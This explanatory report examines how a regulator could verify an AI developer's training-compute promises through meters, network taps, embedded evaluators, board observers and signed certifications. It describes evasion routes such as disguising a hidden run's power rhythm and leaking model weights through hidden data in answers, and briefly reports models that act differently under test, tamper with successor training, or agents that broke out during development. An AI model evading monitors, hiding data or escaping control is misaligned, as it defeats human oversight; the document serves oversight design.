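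In 2027 the developer in the running case will have no regulator to witness a reference, but it can keep the raw current recordings. The regulator can then score them in 2029 against a reference it has witnessed, provided that some of the same chips still work. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per sample, each chip would produce 12.6 terabytes a year. At the storage price used earlier, archiving one year of recordings would cost about $15,000 a year for 100 chips and about $15 million a year for the whole cluster.

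### Fingerprinting the traffic in and out

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, it can be a passive splitter that diverts some of the light and contains no processor to tamper with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes a device that would tap every link between an AI cluster and the outside world. The device would hash the contents of the traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the contents.

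Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two customers receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the regulator later picks that hash, the developer sends both customers' prompts and answers to a secure facility, which repeats the work on the declared model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match is evidence that the declared model produced the packets that left the building. The regulator needs to check only a random sample of the hashes, as with training segments.

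The design avoids the problem of a distrusted chipmaker, because neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The developer receives a copy of every hash on its way to the regulator and can confirm that nothing else leaks. The device also uses random numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message. Neither side controls these numbers, because each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

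Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the hardware in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed would send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They expect existing components to handle that rate, since similar filtering devices already run at 100 gigabits per second and a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could do all the hashing. They estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The developer would also have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic for each year of operation, on about €22.5 million worth of disks. This storage estimate assumes that every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper, and more efficient packaging could reduce it by several orders of magnitude.

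The proposal assumes that guards and inspectors have ruled out every other way for data to leave the building, such as a radio link. It doesn't cover how to repeat the work exactly, whether the declared work is permitted, or what the chips send one another inside the cluster. A forbidden run could therefore still take place, but the aim is to stop its results from getting out.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Rerunning inference doesn't reproduce the original output exactly, so the check has to allow small differences, which leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips could leak 20 megabits per second, enough to send out the weights of a two-terabyte model in about nine days. Making inference exactly repeatable would eliminate most of this leak.

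### Amodo, Lucid and the state of the equipment

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated inference on one rack of H200 chips. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and ways to confirm that a chip's memory has been wiped. It hosted the H200 used in both current-sensing experiments. The researchers have published their recordings, so others can check the analysis without relying on Amodo. The firm gives no price for the pilot or date for a product.

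Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. These tests should be more informative than a vendor's demonstration, because it is still unknown how well any of these instruments work against an owner determined to evade them.

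### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, outside measurement exposed cars that had passed their official test. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed in a California regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen's software recognized laboratory test conditions, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned up the emission controls during the test.

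The researchers had measured only the exhaust, so they could not say why it was so dirty. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the cars still polluted too much on the road. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the results came out. By then, regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. Volkswagen had installed the cheating software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

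An AI developer that knows when and where a regulator is measuring could comply only at those times and places, so the sensors should run all the time or be moved without warning. The regulator also needs some power over the developer, as the car regulators had, because the developer can always offer an innocent explanation for an odd reading. Data centres are harder to test than Volkswagens, which anyone could rent and drive, because installing a meter requires the owner's permission. The university's instruments also measured the regulated pollutant directly, while no sensor outside a chip counts FLOP.

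### What can go into an existing building

| Equipment | Existing building? | What it could help settle in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters on every rack | Yes | Whether racks declared as inference had a training rhythm |
| Current clamps on a sample of chips | Yes | Whether a chip's work resembled its declaration |
| Splitters on links to the outside | Usually, during maintenance | Whether declared models produced the traffic that left |
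| Taps on links between chips | Only in part | What the chips exchanged during a run |
| Inspected rooms with no other way out for data | Mostly new buildings | Whether the taps saw everything |

Developers should install the rack meters first. At an assumed $2,000 each, including a sealed box and installation, meters for the cluster's roughly 1,400 racks would cost $2.8 million, about 2% of the price of one run at the limit. At 20 readings a second and four bytes per reading, they would produce only about 3.5 terabytes a year.

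An auditor who put clamps on 100 randomly chosen chips would have a 98% chance of covering at least one of 4,000 hidden training chips, but only if the developer didn't know which chips had clamps. The developer could see the clamps, so the auditor should move them at short notice.

Taps between chips are harder to add later because a large cluster has so many internal cables. Many of the cables in Nvidia's 72-chip racks are copper, so optical splitters won't work on them. A developer designing a new building could leave space for taps and sealed equipment, route all outside traffic through a few points, and leave room for a meter between any batteries and the chips.

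An outside firm should own the instruments and hold the keys to their enclosures from the start. Readings that the developer collected alone in 2027 would be little better as evidence than its own logs, even if it sent out hashes of them every day, because the developer could have fed the meter a false signal.

### A forbidden run among declared customer service

Suppose the developer declares that all 100,000 chips are serving customers, but 4,000 of them spend 2027 and 2028 on a forbidden training run. At the 1,100 watts per chip in the simulation, the building draws up to 110 megawatts, and the hidden run makes that draw rise and fall by about one megawatt every second. Kimpson and colleagues detected every run that used at least 20% of the power, but did not test one that used only 4%. A single meter on the building would therefore give the regulator little assurance.

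Meters on the racks would work much better. The 4,000 chips fill about 56 racks, and training accounts for nearly everything the meters would measure there. The regulator would see the readings from all 56 racks rise and fall together for months, a pattern that customers' requests would be very unlikely to produce.

A network tap would probably miss the run while it was under way. The other 96,000 chips could each do about 4% more work, and the developer could claim that all 100,000 had shared the work. The traffic would then match the declaration, and the regulator could notice the difference only by knowing each chip's normal speed to within 4%. The tap would become useful once the developer used the new model. If the developer served it to customers under the name of a declared model, its answers would not match the ones the regulator got by rerunning the declared model on the same requests.

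The developer could disguise the rhythm, but this would make training less efficient. If disguised training took 93% more compute for large models, as it did in the small test, a disguised run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than an undisguised run of about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the promise allows without any safety test. To gain anything, the developer would have to hide a much larger run, which would need more chips or more time.

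The developer might also say that the 56 racks were processing documents in bulk, or training a small permitted model that it had forgotten to declare. The meter readings can't show whether either claim is true, so the regulator would have to repeat a sample of the work. If the run took place at a site the regulator didn't know about, the regulator would have no readings from it.

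## Independent evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. Meters and logs record only what they were designed to record, but an embedded evaluator can notice something odd, such as 56 customer-service racks whose power rises and falls together, and ask the engineers about it the same day.

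An embedded evaluator's job is easy to confuse with those of pre-release testers, auditors and court-appointed monitors. A pre-release tester receives a nearly finished model and tries to find out what it can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments of this sort, which check or add to the company's safety claims about its models. An auditor, paid by the client, checks a particular claim against an agreed standard and may visit only a few times a year. The White House accord sets a 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor but doesn't require anyone to work inside the company. A court-appointed monitor arrives after wrongdoing. For example, Volkswagen's guilty plea over its diesel cars obliged it to accept and pay for a monitor for three years. An embedded evaluator starts work without any finding of wrongdoing and, so far,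 only at the developer's invitation.

### What presence adds to records

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the July accident at OpenAI supports its argument, since the agents broke out during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

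In the running example, an evaluator could pick a chip at random and check what it is running. A forbidden run on 4,000 of the 100,000 chips uses 4% of the cluster, so 75 such checks have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. At one check per working day, that takes 15 weeks. The regulator can't do this in 2029 because the chips will be running something else by then. The method works only if the developer doesn't learn which chip was chosen in time to swap the job, and it misses any chips left out of the inventory.

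The evaluator can also testify later. Suppose an evaluator saw the run that began on 1 March 2027 still going on 5 May, and the manager then logged an end date of 22 April. The evaluator could tell the regulator what was on the screen and which engineers were working on the run. Memories are poor evidence after two years, though, so the evaluator would need notes written that day.

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has already shown that an outsider can find problems in how a company reports its own data. In May 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued in its report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer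 as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since shown that the model could not do such research in key fields.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions, with the evidence and reasoning behind them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the main terms.

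A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
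|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
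| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into predefined sensitive categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one such model. If the worst problem they find is in that model, they can't tell the public about it. OpenAI also decides on each request for further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

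Transluce has the clearest route for complaints. It can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can go directly to the committee if that fails. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. A regulator in 2029 would therefore know that managers were not the only people with a full copy, though the committee's copy would still be inside the organization.

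OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample the run's checkpoints and read its monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the run. This is a sensible way to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed, but it would be of little use in the running case, because an evaluator can't tell from studying one run whether there was another.

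Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its work there this autumn, and Transluce accepted none from OpenAI for its pilot. Both evaluators use the developer's computing for free. The developers also supply the evaluators' equipment, which affects who controls the evaluators' notes.

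Other large developers have mostly made statements of support and taken part in shorter exercises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for an assessment covering one month. In September, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft publicly backed embedding outside evaluators.

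### What METR found at Anthropic

The best test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw the scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and how much computing went into each kind of training. The assessment took roughly half a person-year, which would cost about $260,000 at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for a compute auditor.

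METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

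Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which is broader than the predefined categories in its October announcement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR said that redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

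Readers of the public version can conclude from the benchmark data that some acceleration is likely, but those data alone are compatible with a small one. METR saw much more evidence and still settled on a factor of about two, so the redacted evidence evidently did not overturn the public case. Outside readers can't tell how much it strengthened that case. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain.

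The redactions make it much harder to judge whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that they cover the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop it. METR reports that it saw no bottleneck strong enough to do so, but outsiders cannot check this. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published otherwise, and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

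METR has contradicted Anthropic, the company hosting it, which is some reason to trust its word. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

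An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would have accepted its wording. But a finding that Anthropic had broken a promise would be a harder test of METR's independence, because it would harm the company much more. In this case, Amodei was already warning the public that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, raises a deeper objection to any conclusion that rests on hidden evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. The running case is easier in this respect because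 whether a run passed 10^26 FLOP is a question of fact. An evaluator with the kind of computing figures METR saw could answer it with arithmetic, at least for the runs those figures cover.

### Proposed terms

The most systematic proposal is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which the research organization GovAI published in September. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start hosting evaluators now and that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own staff who do comparable work, under terms that both sides fix in advance. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the developer's models are aligned. These subjects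 don't include the total computing in a training run, so the agreement in the running case would have to add it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, focuses on independence. It says a developer should not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie the evaluator's pay to its findings. The letter asks developers to admit several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. It also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It says evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, talk to staff one on one, and be able to reach the board without going through management.

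The Forum would allow redaction only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect a few interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. A safety agreement could also make the redactions themselves expire. A training secret from 2027 would probably be worth much less to a competitor in 2029, but a regulator might still need the passage that contained it.

Apollo Research puts most weight on the right to explain the limits of its assessment, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI agreed to this, so Apollo's reports can list the questions it was unable to assess. This right places little burden on the developer and makes a partial assessment much less misleading, because readers can tell whether an evaluator who found no violation saw every job on the cluster or only three that management chose.

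### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

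Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in writing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. In the running case, suppose an engineer told an evaluator that a run had continued until 9 May. The evaluator could not publish the remark on its own, but could check it against the job records if the agreed access covered them. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also lets the company learn what its staff have been saying, and staff who know this will probably say less.

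OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish best practices. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for the safety claims they are assessing.

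A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and a company has good security reasons not to open its entire message archive immediately. The point about standards is weaker, because the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier. Some evaluators had already adopted its AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document the terms of this pilot. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily admitted credible partners, but he concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention that commitment.

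### Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and corporate monitors

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

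Decent evidence suggests that bank supervision works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention made safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. But the study measured hours of supervision, so it can't isolate the effect of having supervisors work inside the bank.

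Examiners on site have also missed very large problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had more than 60 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the bank had left the portfolio out of routine reports to the agency, and that the examiners had not followed up when the bank repeatedly breached its own risk limits. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about why supervisors missed the risks behind the financial crisis. The staff described deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up, and some called it capture, meaning that supervisors had come to see things as the banks did.

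The Comptroller's office spends more than $1 billion a year, which it raises mostly from fees on banks. At $500,000 a person, METR's team of six would cost $3 million a year. A team of 60 would cost $30 million, which is under 2% of the value of a year of the cluster's time in the running case. Developers could afford far more evaluators than they have let in, although there may not be enough qualified people to hire.

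Nuclear power offers a better model for access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Its rules require the owner to give them "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid staff to announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks. Inspectors can stay at one plant for up to seven years, a limit meant to stop them growing too close to the people they inspect. The commission bills plants roughly $300 an hour, so two full-time inspectors cost about $1.2 million a year.

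Even this didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the commission should have found the corrosion but had inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. Inspectors had seen signs of the corrosion, such as filters that kept clogging, but hadn't recognized what those signs meant.

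Much less is known about how well corporate monitors work. US prosecutors impose them through agreements with companies, and the GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether those agreements were effective. Monitors can be expensive. Zimmer, which makes artificial joints, expected to pay the firm of former attorney general John Ashcroft between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months of monitoring. Monitors' findings often stay secret, too. In 2017 a federal appeals court allowed a monitor's report on HSBC's controls against money laundering to remain sealed.

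These precedents suggest that evaluators' dependence on the host company is a bigger weakness in the AI arrangements than capture. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and got deeper access in October, so its criticism evidently didn't lead Anthropic to shut it out. But a developer can send its evaluators home, which a bank can't do with its examiners. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a law settles these matters, a contract could at least require several months' notice before access ends and let the evaluator tell the public and the regulator why it is leaving.

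Selective access is harder to fix. JPMorgan's examiners had legal powers and still didn't see the portfolio that mattered. A right to see everything is of limited use to people who mainly look at what the company reports. Evaluators should choose some of their own subjects at random and follow up anything nobody can explain, even if it seems minor. In the running case, a group of chips whose repair tickets never close might be the equivalent of a clogged filter.

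### What evaluators should write down now

METR and Transluce write their reports for today's readers. A regulator in 2029 would also want the working papers behind those reports, which an evaluator can prepare with almost no extra work.

The most useful record is probably a dated list of every request for access, with the developer's answer. Refusals that look harmless one at a time may form a pattern, for example if they all concern the same building. The evaluator should also hash each important document it sees, such as a job database or a safety report, so that the regulator can check whether the file the developer produces in 2029 is the same. For each random check of a chip, the evaluator should record the chip's identifier, the time, the declared job, and, if possible, a hash of the weights in use.

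Before publishing a redacted report, the evaluator could add random bytes to each removed passage, hash the result, and print the hash in place of the text. If the regulator later obtained the passage and its random bytes, it could confirm that nobody had changed the wording since publication. If METR and Anthropic had done this in November, a future inquiry could check each passage of the redacted evidence on bottlenecks.

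The notes also have to be kept where the developer can't alter or delete them, so they can't be stored only on the developer's equipment. The evaluator should send a hash of each day's notes to an outside witness and leave an encrypted copy with an escrow agent. Because the notes contain the developer's secrets, the key to that copy should be split among several parties.

Evaluators change jobs, and the organization that employed one in 2027 may have closed by 2029. At the end of a posting, each evaluator should therefore sign a statement of what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and how sure they are. The contract should state that confidentiality doesn't prevent them from giving this statement to the regulator or answering its questions. In the United States, a confidentiality clause generally doesn't excuse anyone from a subpoena, but a regulator shouldn't have to go to court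 to hear from a willing witness.

This record-keeping could make engineers more guarded. Somebody who would explain over lunch why a run was late may say nothing if the explanation goes into a file for the government. As a compromise, the evaluator could record the facts about the run but keep the engineer's name in a separate sealed file, which the regulator can open only if it needs to question that person. This won't reassure everyone, particularly on a small team where the facts alone would identify the source.

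## Board observers, signed certifications and staff who report

Evaluators can learn a lot about what a developer's models and chips did, but much less about what its leaders knew. In 2029 the regulator will care about both, because a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could result from a scheduling mistake or from a decision by the developer's leaders. Evidence about what the leaders knew has to come from people who were present when they made decisions, or from statements the leaders signed.

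A board observer has the right to attend board meetings and receive board papers, but not to vote. The right usually comes from a contract, often with an investor. Directors vote and owe the company duties of care and loyalty, so shareholders can sue a director who neglects those duties. An observer normally owes only what the contract says. In 2019 a US appeals court relied on this difference when investors in Tibet Pharmaceuticals sued two observers over a misleading prospectus. It held that the observers weren't liable as directors would have been, partly because they couldn't vote and shareholders couldn't remove them.

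| Role | Votes on the board? | Answers to | What they could tell the regulator in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | The company and its shareholders | What the board knew, and why it decided as it did |
| Board observer | No | Whoever appointed them | What managers told the board, and when |
| Embedded evaluator | No | An independent organization | What the models and jobs they inspected were doing |

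A board observer might testify that on 10 March 2027 managers showed the board a forecast that a training run would pass 10^26 FLOP, and that nobody asked about a safety test. No log or power meter could provide that evidence. But the observer can't know what the chips computed, so if a slide gives the size of a run as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the observer can confirm only that the board was shown that figure, not that it was correct.

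Observers also see only what managers bring to the board, which can be very little. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### Terms that decide whether the seat is useful

An observer whom the chief executive picks and can dismiss has little reason to challenge the company. Under a safety agreement, the regulator should choose the observer. The developer could object to a candidate on grounds such as a conflict of interest, but should not be able to remove a sitting observer without the regulator's consent.

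The observer needs to attend the safety and audit committees as well as the full board, and to receive, within a few days, a copy of every decision to start or extend a large run. Many boards meet only about once a quarter, and the full cluster in the running case needs 29 days to reach the limit, so a forbidden run could start and finish between two meetings.

Observer contracts usually let the board exclude the observer from discussions with its lawyers, because legal advice is normally confidential even in court and a company can lose that protection by letting an outsider listen. But managers can easily abuse the exclusion by inviting a lawyer to any awkward discussion and calling it legal advice. The agreement should therefore require the minutes to record when the observer left, who stayed, the general subject and the reason. If the minutes showed that the observer had to leave every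 time the board discussed one particular data centre, the regulator would know to investigate it.

The most important term in a board observer's contract is the right to report a suspected breach directly to the regulator, without the company's permission. An ordinary observer signs a confidentiality agreement and reports, at most, to the investor who appointed them, so they can't alert the regulator. Developers would probably accept a narrower right more easily. It might cover only the size of training runs, the timing of safety tests and false statements about either.

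### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had almost no warning when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. After Altman returned, Microsoft pushed for a board seat, and OpenAI announced that its new board would include a non-voting Microsoft observer. According to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting observer position on OpenAI board* (2023), the observer could attend meetings and see confidential information but had no say in choosing directors.

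Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), it wrote that the new board had made significant progress and that the role was no longer necessary. But competition authorities in the EU, the UK and the US were examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which it had reportedly invested $13 billion. A competition lawyer quoted in Chan's *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies* (2024) thought that this scrutiny had heavily influenced the decision. OpenAI had reportedly planned to give an Apple executive a similar seat, but decided to have no observers and to hold regular meetings with partners and investors instead.

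The episode suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a board observer, at least one who represents a major investor. It is only weak evidence that an observer helps anyone check whether a developer keeps its promises, because Microsoft's representative worked for Microsoft and published nothing. The competition problem would be worse if a rival AI company held the seat, so an observer under a safety agreement should come from outside the AI industry.

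OpenAI has since created a role closer to what the regulator would want. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, could attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board. Kolter sits on the board of the foundation that oversees the company, but not on the company's board. This lets someone responsible for safety see how business decisions are made, though Kolter answers to the foundation rather than to an outside Verifier.

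### Directors whom the government approves

The US government has long relied on directors it approves to help oversee companies it doesn't fully trust. When a foreign-owned company wants to do classified work, the Defense Department may require a special security agreement, like the one that covers the US subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems. The board must then include outside directors who are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. The department must approve these directors, and they must outnumber the owner's representatives. The outside directors also sit on a permanent security committee and oversee contacts between the company and its foreign parent.

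These directors are much stronger than observers because they have a vote and must report violations to the government. But their presence on a board achieves little if nobody reads their reports. The Government Accountability Office found in *Industrial Security* (2005) that the Defense Department couldn't ensure that its oversight of such companies was sufficient, partly because it didn't systematically collect and analyse the information it needed.

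The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, uses similar agreements. Some include an outside monitor whom the company pays and the government approves. In 2024 the committee published a case in which a company's majority shareholders had removed all its independent directors, which left the post of security director vacant and the security committee unable to function. The penalty was $8.5 million, a very small sum for a leading AI developer. An AI agreement should treat an empty seat as a breach from the first day and bar large training runs until somebody fills it.

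### The accord's board committees

The White House accord relies on independent directors instead of observers. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that a committee of each company's board should receive reports from the teams that run the safety controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. Stan adds that the companies aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. President Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding.

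These committees could produce useful evidence, because an auditor's report to a committee proves that directors received a warning on a certain date. Their independence will vary, however. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace any director. The accord also doesn't require the committees to publish anything or keep particular records. A committee could fill much of this gap by resolving at its first meeting to record every approval of a large run, and any dissents, in its minutes and to send a hash of the minutes to an outside witness the same day.

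### Signed certifications

A certification is a statement signed by a named executive. If the statement is false, that executive has lied, but the certification adds no new information about the chips.

The usual model for signed certifications is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in those controls and any fraud involving managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful.

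The effects of certification are hard to separate from those of the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues studied the first round of certifications, in August 2002, and found no sign that share prices responded to whether executives had signed, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the act companies manipulated their accounts less but did more to improve their results by changing how they ran the business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An AI developer that had to certify the size of its training runs might likewise move work into whatever the definition left out, so the certificate should also cover the attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning.

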